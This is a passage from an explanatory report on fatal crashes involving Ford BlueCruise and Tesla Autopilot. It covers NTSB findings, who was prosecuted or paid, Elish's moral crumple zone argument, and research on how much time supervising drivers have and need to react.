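Emergency braking was switched on in both Fords and did not activate in either. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing from the crash, so it is unclear whether the car ever detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the module recorded a moving vehicle ahead, probably the Genesis, until 1.8 seconds before impact. It then recorded nothing until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected the stationary Elantra. Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the level for the Elantra was 0. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

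The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what these systems could handle. The main testing programs had not checked this because their stopped-vehicle tests only went up to about 50 mph.

A new federal standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph. But the NTSB calculated that if a car at 74 mph began braking where a car at 62 mph would have to, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study the board cites, slowing to that speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Such braking might well have saved the Honda's driver, regardless of where the Ford's driver was looking.

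### How BlueCruise allowed 72 mph in a 45 mph zone

Ford let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph on any approved highway, whatever the speed limit. The Mach-E also had an optional feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that used map data and road signs to adjust the car's speed to the limit. Drivers could leave it off while using BlueCruise, or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

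The car did not record whether this feature was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the Ford was going 27 mph over the limit, and even the most permissive setting would have allowed only 65 mph. The work zone did not affect BlueCruise because the lanes were still wide enough and the markings were clear.

Ford left drivers to act on information available to the car, as Tesla did with road type. The NTSB objected that drivers who choose their own speed must judge how well emergency braking works at night, at high speed and when approaching stationary vehicles. Few drivers know this, and Ford's manual was unclear about it.

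In the Philadelphia crash, driving at 45 mph could have given the driver nearly three more seconds to notice the Elantra. The NTSB found that the lower speed would also have made the collision warning and emergency braking more likely to help.

### The probable causes

In San Antonio, the NTSB's probable cause was that the Ford driver did not react to the Honda because he was distracted, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system". The board attributed his distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It also listed two contributing factors. BlueCruise and the emergency braking could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda had stopped in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk.

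In Philadelphia, the board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and because she was distracted, "likely from cell phone use". It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

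Neither probable cause statement lists the driver monitoring system. This is odd, because the board had named Tesla's weak monitoring as a contributing factor in Mountain View, and its findings on Ford are nearly as critical. The board found that Ford's system "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" because of the timer, and that its blind spot would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without an alert. The board doesn't explain the omission. It may have considered Ford's system better than Tesla's, and in San Antonio the monitoring had at least alerted the driver twice. Someone who reads only the probable causes would not learn that Ford's system had rated both drivers as attentive.

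The evidence for overreliance is also weaker in Philadelphia. The driver had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds. The car recorded her eyes off the road at 77 mph shortly before she switched BlueCruise on, although she may have been looking at the instruments. She was drunk and speeding, and might have crashed in a car with no automation.

### What the board asked for

The NTSB made six new recommendations, none of them addressed to drivers:

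- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including on maximum speeds and on keeping drivers engaged.
- NHTSA should require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record data about the automation, including alerts to the driver.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away.
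- Ford should make the same improvements to its own monitoring.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding.

The board also repeated its call for new cars to detect drunk drivers. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024, and the department missed the deadline.

The recommendation on glances directly addresses the San Antonio crash, and European safety tests already count glances this way. More alerts alone might not have saved the Honda's driver, since the second alert came eight seconds before impact. It would probably help more to keep the alert going until the driver has looked at the road long enough to take in what is there.

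The data recommendations respond to how little Ford knew about the crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. The NTSB told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened. Investigators needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so they would leave the cars already on the road as they are.

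Stricter monitoring will annoy some drivers and may lead them to use Level 2 less. That would be a drawback if Level 2 prevented crashes, as Tesla argued in the Key Largo case. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study covered older cars from just two manufacturers, but it suggests that less use of Level 2 would not lead to many more deaths.

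### Ford's response and NHTSA's investigation

NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said in a news release on the agency's findings that manufacturers and regulators must ensure that these systems keep road users safe (NTSB, 2026). According to Newsday, Ford says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The first claim is true, but the second is harder to accept after two crashes in which the monitoring rated the drivers as attentive.

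NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024, after learning of the two crashes. It upgraded the investigation in January 2025, according to its *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then the agency had found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involving other Fords with a hands-on system.

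NHTSA had also collected 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. A recurring complaint was that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. In many of these cases, the driver had to brake hard or the car's collision avoidance activated. These reports are evidence that drivers sometimes catch the failure and that it surprised owners.

The agency said it would examine whether drivers are able to respond when BlueCruise reaches its limits. In its June 2025 *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, NHTSA asked Ford for any research on how quickly drivers react in hands-free mode and for Ford's assessment of how well owners understand what the system can do. It also asked what BlueCruise does in construction zones and what kinds of misuse Ford had considered when designing it. The investigation was still open then, and there has been no known recall of BlueCruise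 since.

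## Who was held responsible in other cases

Criminal cases determine who goes to prison over a crash, and lawsuits and private settlements determine who pays the victims. These outcomes help test the common worry that human overseers are there mainly to take the blame.

### Elish's argument

Elish (2019) gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, a person with only "limited control" absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

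One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

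Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that the stall warning stopped when the nose was dangerously high and started again whenever a pilot lowered it, so the right action set off the alarm. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. The pilots had over four minutes, far longer than any of the drivers in these crashes, and still did not work out what was wrong.

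Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and software while the rules leave responsibility with the person at the controls. US aviation rules still make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer handles. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, and only the pilot is left to blame. NHTSA reasoned similarly when it closed its first Autopilot inquiry in 2017 because the system had performed as designed. News coverage then tends to fix blame on the operator before anyone has published a detailed investigation.

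Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had typed incorrect commands, but the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the display showed that the machine had delivered no dose. The machine had also failed to work as designed, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. By this reasoning, drivers are more likely to be blamed, because fatal Level 2 crashes often make the news quickly and the manufacturer can usually say that the system worked as designed and that the driver could have seen the hazard.

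The idea is hard to test because every supervising driver has "limited control" in some sense. No driver controls how the software behaves, even one who could have stopped the car by tapping the brake. It is more useful to ask whether the person could realistically have prevented the harm and whether the company escaped responsibility. Court outcomes also test Elish's argument only indirectly, because she was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expected perceptions to influence the law.

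### The Gardena and Philadelphia prosecutions

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car. (Rafaela Vasquez's indictment came earlier, but she was operating a test car.)

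Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty, then no contest, which let him accept a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge sentenced him to probation in June 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and he later had to pay $23,000 in restitution. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reports that his sentence included two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service.

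Because of the plea, no jury considered how long he could have seen the red light or how Autopilot had affected his attention. But a driver leaving a freeway at 74 mph has an obvious reason to brake, so it is hard to see him as having little control. According to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023), one victim's spouse blamed both him and Tesla, and experts saw the charges as a warning to drivers who rely on systems like Autopilot. The warning may discourage drivers from picking up a phone, but it will do less for those whose minds wander without their noticing.

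In Philadelphia, the woman whose Ford hit two stopped cars in March 2024 faces charges including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter, tampering with evidence and texting while driving, according to NBC Philadelphia. She turned herself in in September 2024. No verdict or plea is known, and she is presumed innocent.

Her lawyer says Pennsylvania law requires proof that her intoxication caused the crash, according to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024). The defence has some grounds to dispute this, because the stopped cars may have come into view late and Ford's systems performed poorly. But if the NTSB is right that she was drunk and speeding, she made those choices before the software could fail, so she is a poor example of a moral crumple zone.

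### No known charges against a company

No company is known to have faced criminal charges in the United States over a fatal crash involving driver assistance or a test car. Prosecutors cleared Uber in 2019 and did not explain why. The Justice Department opened an inquiry in 2023 into how Tesla and Elon Musk market the company's technology, according to Fortune (2024). That inquiry has led to no known charges.

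A civil case is the closest a court has come to the question. After Jeremy Banner died in the Delray Beach crash, his estate sued Tesla and asked for punitive damages. Under Florida law, the estate had to show that Tesla's conduct was as bad as criminal manslaughter. The trial judge let the estate make the claim, reasoning that Tesla had known about the risk from crossing traffic, had not confined Autopilot to suitable roads, and had monitored drivers by measuring steering force when it could have used a camera.

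In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The judges wrote that even gross negligence is not enough for punitive damages. They found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its Level 2 features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". They also noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers and complied with industry and regulatory standards.

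The court said that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist. That is a good answer to the complaint about crossing traffic, but not to the other two, because General Motors was already doing what those complaints faulted Tesla for not doing. Complying with regulatory standards also means little when the United States had no performance standards for monitoring drivers.

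Gross negligence was enough to convict the Gardena driver of a felony in California, but a Florida court ruled that it was not enough for punitive damages against a manufacturer. This doesn't prove a double standard, because the two states' laws differ. About five months after the Florida ruling, the Key Largo jury still awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

### What drivers' families can recover

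A company can be partly at fault for a crash and still owe the driver nothing. In the Key Largo case, Tesla had to pay for its 33% share of the fault because the victims were bystanders. George McGee had settled with them separately. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if a driver with 67% of the fault had sued, he would have collected nothing in most states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Elish's argument fits these cases better than it fits most of the prosecutions, because a jury could find that the design helped cause a death and the driver's family would still bear the whole loss.

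California is one of the exceptions, since a family there can recover part of its losses even if the driver was mostly to blame. Even so, in 2023 a Southern California jury found for Tesla in a suit over the death of Micah Lee in a 2019 crash. Fortune reported in 2024 that the trial focused on whether misperceptions about Autopilot had contributed. The verdict means the plaintiffs did not prove their case against Tesla, but it does not settle how much Lee was to blame.

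Tesla settled the family's suit over the Mountain View crash in April 2024 for an undisclosed amount. A jury would have had to weigh Autopilot's steering error against strong evidence that the driver was playing a game, so neither side could be confident of the result.

### The name "Autopilot" and the fire truck

At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a 2014 Model S on Interstate 680 in California when it hit a fire truck. The truck was parked across the lanes with its emergency lights on to protect the scene of an earlier crash. Mendoza Martinez died, and his brother was seriously injured. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026), Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and data from the car reportedly showed that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. If so, this is another case in which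 steering contact was a poor sign of attention.

In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), the driver's family argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed this claim to proceed. Judge Vince Chhabria called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", citing the family's allegations that Tesla employees had expressed concern about it and that German regulators had asked the company to change it.

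The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested, because Chhabria was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed and had to take its allegations as true. He did not find that the name had misled Mendoza. He also held that some of Musk's statements, including one that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, could support a claim, but the family would need evidence that Mendoza had relied on them. The complaint had identified only the name as something he relied on. Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed information, because the family had not shown that the company had a duty to disclose it.

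Tesla said Mendoza had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. A jury trial was due to start on 26 October 2026, but Tesla settled less than two months before then, on undisclosed terms.

The dispute about the name matters when judging how much blame a driver deserves, because a misleading name can strengthen his excuse for not watching, while warnings weaken it. But showing which influenced a particular driver more requires evidence about him, and that is hard to find after his death.

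### The pedestrian in Arizona

In 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway. Sun glare had caused several cars to crash, and she had gotten out of her car to help direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

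This might have been a strong case for Elish's argument. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and glare that blinds a camera can also blind a driver, so the human backup may fail at the same moment as the software. NHTSA opened an investigation after the crash and later found that, in crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect poor camera visibility until immediately before impact. In some of them, it did not alert the driver in time to react.

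On the other hand, a driver who cannot see should slow down without needing an alert. How much control this driver had, which no jury will now decide, depends on when the glare became severe and what the driver could see through it.

### When the machine takes the blame

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving and told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out".

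The car's data are evidence that the software did not drive it into the house. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that Full Self-Driving was engaged but that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, prosecutors say he held the pedal down for about six seconds, just after the software had signalled and begun a left turn. Investigators found no evidence of a stuck pedal, mechanical failure, seizure, stroke, alcohol or drugs.

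Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, which carries 2 to 20 years in prison. They cite web searches in which he complained that Full Self-Driving was "too timid" as evidence that he sped up on purpose. That complaint might explain why he would press the accelerator at a stop sign, but hardly why he would keep it floored while heading for a house. Electrek suspects that he panicked and hit the wrong pedal, which would be a mistake and not necessarily the recklessness that manslaughter requires in Texas. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

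Electrek also argues that Full Self-Driving played a role, because it lets drivers control the speed with the pedals while the car steers. That could encourage a bad habit, but drivers press the wrong pedal in ordinary cars too. On the evidence so far, the driver's use of the pedals explains this crash much better than the software does. Avila's family has sued Tesla.

A 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, had a similar history. InsideEVs reported that security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, although early reports had said nobody had been in it. InsideEVs also reported that, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, Autopilot had not been engaged.

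The first accounts of these two crashes blamed the machine, whereas Elish expects the first accounts of an accident to blame the operator. Recordings later indicated that the driver was responsible. Good records can therefore protect companies, as well as drivers, from false blame.

### What the settlements hide

Since 2024, Tesla has settled at least six suits over deaths. One was the Banner suit, settled confidentially in July 2025, days before the Key Largo trial, according to Sri's *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* reports that Tesla also settled with the Gardena victims' families and with the family of a teenager killed in another California crash, weeks after the Key Largo verdict.

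Companies settle even cases they might win, because trials are expensive and a single verdict can be enormous. Families also have reasons to settle, including delay. The Key Largo plaintiffs first sued in 2021, and the appeal was still pending five years later. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* instead treats Tesla's settlements as an admission that it cannot win in front of a jury. It says that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle, but Tesla also went to trial in the Micah Lee case and won.

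When a settlement amount is undisclosed, nobody outside the case can tell whether Tesla paid a small sum to end a weak claim or a large one to avoid a trial it expected to lose. In the Arizona case, the public doesn't know whether the driver contributed to the settlement. Settlements also keep much of the evidence from the public. This matters less for Mountain View and Delray Beach, where the NTSB had already published detailed reconstructions. The fire truck crash and Story's death have no comparable public account of what the driver could have seen and when. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA don't provide one either, because Tesla redacts the narratives in nearly all of them, according to Electrek.

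Confidentiality also bears directly on Elish's argument, because a company can pay for its share of the harm and still leave the driver with most of the public blame. In Gardena, the driver's conviction is public, but the evidence against Tesla never went before a jury and the size of its payment is secret.

### The outcomes compared

At least seven of the supervising drivers in these cases survived, and four are known to have faced criminal charges. Two have been convicted, and neither went to prison. No company was charged, so the criminal blame in these cases fell on the nearest human, as Elish feared. But none of the four drivers was clearly powerless to prevent the crash. Vasquez comes closest, because Uber designed her job and removed her backup, though even she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

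Elish's argument fits the civil cases less well, since Uber and Tesla have often paid. Her concern that the technology is protected applies more to what the public can learn from those cases than to whether the companies pay.

In the table, the NTSB's probable cause comes first, followed by some of the contributing factors. Traffic tickets do not count as prosecutions.

| Crash | Who or what was named as the cause | Who was prosecuted | Who paid |
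|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | NTSB: truck driver and Tesla driver; Autopilot's design contributed | Nobody known | No payment known |
| Mountain View, 2018 | NTSB: Autopilot's steering and the driver's lack of response; weak monitoring contributed | Nobody known; the driver died | Tesla, amount undisclosed |
| Tempe, 2018 | NTSB: the operator; Uber's safety failings, Arizona's oversight and the pedestrian contributed | The operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and got probation | Uber, amount undisclosed |
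| Delray Beach, 2019 | NTSB: truck driver and Tesla driver; Autopilot's design and NHTSA's inaction contributed | Nobody known | Tesla, amount undisclosed |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Jury: driver 67%, Tesla 33% | Nobody known | The driver settled; Tesla owes about $243 million but has appealed |
| Micah Lee, California, 2019 | Jury found for Tesla | Nobody known; the driver died | Tesla owed nothing under the verdict |
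| Gardena, 2019 | The driver, through his conviction | The driver, who pleaded no contest to manslaughter and got probation | The driver, $23,000 in restitution; Tesla, amount undisclosed |
| Fire truck, California, 2023 | No court finding | Nobody known; the driver died | Tesla, amount undisclosed |
| Johna Story, Arizona, 2023 | No court finding | Nobody known | Tesla settled on undisclosed terms; the driver's share, if any, is not public |
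| San Antonio, 2024 | NTSB: the Ford driver; the limits of Ford's systems and the stopped Honda contributed | Nobody known | No payment known |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | NTSB: the Ford driver; her speed and Ford's speed-control design contributed | The driver; no known outcome | No payment known |
| Katy, 2026 | NTSB: still undecided, but the driver had fully pressed the accelerator | The driver, for manslaughter; no known outcome | No payment known; the family has sued Tesla |

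## How much time a supervising driver has and needs

Whether these drivers deserved the blame depends partly on how many seconds they had to react and how many a person needs. Investigators can usually estimate the time available from the car's speed and how far ahead the driver could see. The time needed is less certain, because it depends on where the driver is looking, what they expect to see and whether the car gives a useful warning.

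### Calculating the time

The time available is the distance from which the driver could first see the hazard, divided by the car's speed:

*time available = sight distance ÷ speed*

In Key Largo, George McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). He was driving at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second), so he had at least 11 seconds before he reached it.

To stop, a driver must first react, and the car keeps its full speed in the meantime. Once the driver brakes, the speed falls steadily to zero, so the car covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed. At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, braking takes *v/a* seconds and *v²/2a* metres. The driver can stop only if the reaction distance and the braking distance together fit within the sight distance. Dividing both distances by the speed gives the latest point at which the driver must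 start to respond, measured as time to collision:

*time needed = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

McGee needed about 3.5 seconds of warning (1.5 + 27.7 ÷ 14), assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². He could have kept looking at the floor for seven seconds after the junction came into view and still stopped in time.

Autopilot's abort alert came 1.65 seconds before impact. Braking alone takes about two seconds, so nobody could have stopped in that time. McGee would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph if he had braked the instant the alert appeared, and at about 60 mph if he had taken 1.5 seconds to react.

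These results depend only slightly on the assumptions. The NTSB's assumption that a car like the Mach-E can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on a dry, level road would cut McGee's 3.5 seconds to 2.9. Speed matters more, because driving faster shortens the time available and lengthens the time needed. In Philadelphia, driving at the 45 mph limit instead of 72 mph would have raised the available time from about 5 seconds to 7.9 and cut the time needed from 3.8 seconds to 2.9.

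### The crashes compared

The table applies the same calculation to seven crashes and repeats it for a slower reaction time of 2.7 seconds. That is the average time drivers take to respond when an automated car signals them to take over, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover research. The Mountain View figures come from the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

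| Crash | Speed | Seconds available | Seconds needed to stop (1.5 s reaction) | Seconds needed to stop (2.7 s reaction) | Last warning about the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | 74 mph | Up to 10.4, but less once the truck began to cross | 3.9 | 5.1 | None |
| Mountain View | 65 mph | 5.9 from when the car steered left; about 4 from inside the gore | 3.6 | 4.8 | None |
| Tempe | 44 mph | 3.9 on the straight; 5.6 at most | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 seconds before impact |
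| Delray Beach | 69 mph | About 4 at most | 3.7 | 4.9 | None |
| Key Largo | 62 mph | 11 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.65 seconds, without giving a cause |
| San Antonio | 75 mph | 12 | 3.9 | 5.1 | None |
| Philadelphia | 72 mph | 5 at most | 3.8 | 5.0 | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |

In Key Largo and San Antonio, the drivers had more than twice the time they needed, even with the slower reaction. The Williston driver probably had time to spare too, although estimates of how much vary. In sight-line tests that NHTSA (2018) presented at an industry meeting, a driver could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and all of it from 961 feet, or 13 and 9 seconds away at 74 mph. According to a news story on techyes, NHTSA's defect investigators used a figure of seven seconds. That is still enough time to stop. The investigators called seven seconds a "period of extended distraction" and considered longer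 distractions "uncommon, but foreseeable", which is a reason for manufacturers to design for them.

Drivers had much less time to spare in the other crashes. In Tempe, an operator watching the road would have had about one second to spare on the straight, and an operator with the slower reaction would probably have been too late to stop. At the speed she was going, the Philadelphia driver had at most about a second to spare, and perhaps none if the car ahead blocked her view.

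The Delray Beach crash is the hardest to blame on the driver. Even if he was watching the road, he had only about a third of a second to recognise that the truck was crossing and still have time to stop. A careful driver going 69 mph would quite possibly also have hit the truck, though probably at a lower speed.

A driver can also avoid a crash by steering. Moving a car two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, not counting the time to straighten up, so at highway speeds steering can be quicker than braking. The Mountain View driver had twice steered back within two seconds. But steering requires clear space and enough grip. McGee's road ended at the junction, and in Philadelphia the driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and lost control.

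Braking too late to stop can also save lives. In the last five seconds before impact, the San Antonio driver was first recorded looking at the road with 3.6 seconds left, slightly too late for a full stop. If he had recognised the danger then and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph instead of 75, and its driver would probably have survived.

### Drivers recalled by an alert

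Most of these drivers had enough time if they were already watching the road, but none did if they were waiting for a warning about the hazard. This is the most important distinction in the table, because it means a manufacturer can be right that the driver could have stopped and the driver can also be right that the car gave no useful warning.

A driver with the average takeover time would need an alert about five seconds before impact to stop from highway speed. But planning for the average would leave many drivers too little time. The 2.72-second average in the takeover review covers 520 cases, and the mean times in the underlying studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the same review, 1,143 takeovers reported for four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. Drivers can react quickly, but a fast average in one setting is weak evidence of how quickly they will react in another.

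Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, describe some reasons why takeover times vary. They cite Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which measured the effects of urgency, the time allowed, other tasks and the type of alert. They also cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with no urgent reason to take over took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The longest of those times should not be applied to an emergency, since people hurry when they see danger.

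*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found in an experiment that drivers reacted sooner when they had less time, but handled the car more abruptly and less well. It attributes this to drivers not having enough time to take in the surrounding traffic. Drivers are therefore only beginning to take control when they first move the wheel or a pedal.

Alerts in cars on the market can come much later than drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations at the limits of their steering systems. When the cars drifted out of their lane, the takeover request came only 0.56 seconds beforehand in one car and 0.47 seconds in the other. A driver who waited for the request would be outside the lane before an average response began, though drivers may have a little longer to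 recover because leaving a lane does not always cause a crash.

All these takeover times also apply only when the car alerts the driver to take over, which a Level 2 car cannot do if it has not detected the hazard. The most useful alert in that case is one about the driver's attention, since the car can give it without detecting the hazard. The San Antonio driver received one in time to stop but did not keep looking at the road.

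### Why people stop monitoring

The classic experiment on monitoring reliable automation comes from aviation psychology. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The volunteers also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at this when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency.

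But when monitoring was the volunteers' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This complicates the common claim that people can't monitor machines. The volunteers became complacent when something else competed for their attention. That fits the crashes in which a driver was using a phone, a game or a navigation screen, and is a good reason to keep such distractions away from supervising drivers.

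Removing distractions may not be enough over a long drive. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving, but it declined more steeply in Level 2, as drivers gave more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. Lee and colleagues point out that pressing a button is not the same as braking or steering.

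A gradual decline in attention also can't explain every crash. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the Tempe car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. But in Delray Beach, Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds, and in Philadelphia, the driver had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds. If automation made those two drivers inattentive, it was probably because of habits from earlier trips or because they decided to do something else once the car was steering.

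Lee and colleagues tested driving responses in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each of the 48 drivers drove on a 30 mph urban road four times, manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, each by day and after dark. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and three of them became real hazards. When driving manually, most drivers responded before a possible hazard became a real one, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had.

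The researchers had told the drivers that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. The drivers had little reason to expect the car to brake for them, but they still tended to react later. Correcting exaggerated beliefs about a system will probably not remove the delay entirely. The study is limited because participants met far more hazards than they would on an ordinary trip and may have been unusually alert.

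The same drivers also noticed hazards later in the dark than in daylight. Five of the seven crashes in the table happened in the dark, when a calculated sight distance is most likely to overstate how early a driver would recognise the danger.

Studies on real roads that the NTSB cites suggest that drivers using Level 2 systems are more likely to use phones, in-car screens or otherwise do other things than when they drive manually, and that they look away from the road for longer at a time. Some of this may be sensible adjustment, because drivers also tend to look away more when they judge the situation to be safe. But a stopped car on an otherwise empty highway is dangerous partly because drivers may think the road is safe and look away.

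### Short glances and rare hazards

A driver who looks up in time may still need longer than usual to react. Horrey and Wickens (2007) tested this in a simulator by occasionally introducing a hazard just as the driver looked back at the road, with about 2.5 seconds left before a collision. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often.

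Those drivers were steering manually, so automation did not cause the delay. At 75 mph, a car travels 55 feet in that half second. Two of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen lasted 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. If his reaction time rose to 2 seconds, he would have needed about 4.4 seconds to stop.

His looks at the road were a bigger problem, because none of the last three lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. People can recognise a hazard that quickly, but mainly when they expect one. In laboratory research that the NTSB cites, half of the road clips contained a hazard, and young viewers needed about a quarter of a second of video to reach 80% accuracy, while older viewers needed just under half a second. In a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, participants missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

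*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reports that study, in which participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard that called for an immediate response. Overall, they missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare than when they were common. Telling participants about this tendency beforehand did not help, which suggests that warnings in owner's manuals may not help either.

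Song and Wolfe combined the results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether people notice the most dangerous hazards however rare they are. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall. But even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips, they missed hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained one as when half did. The effect was much weaker when participants did not learn after each clip whether they had been right.

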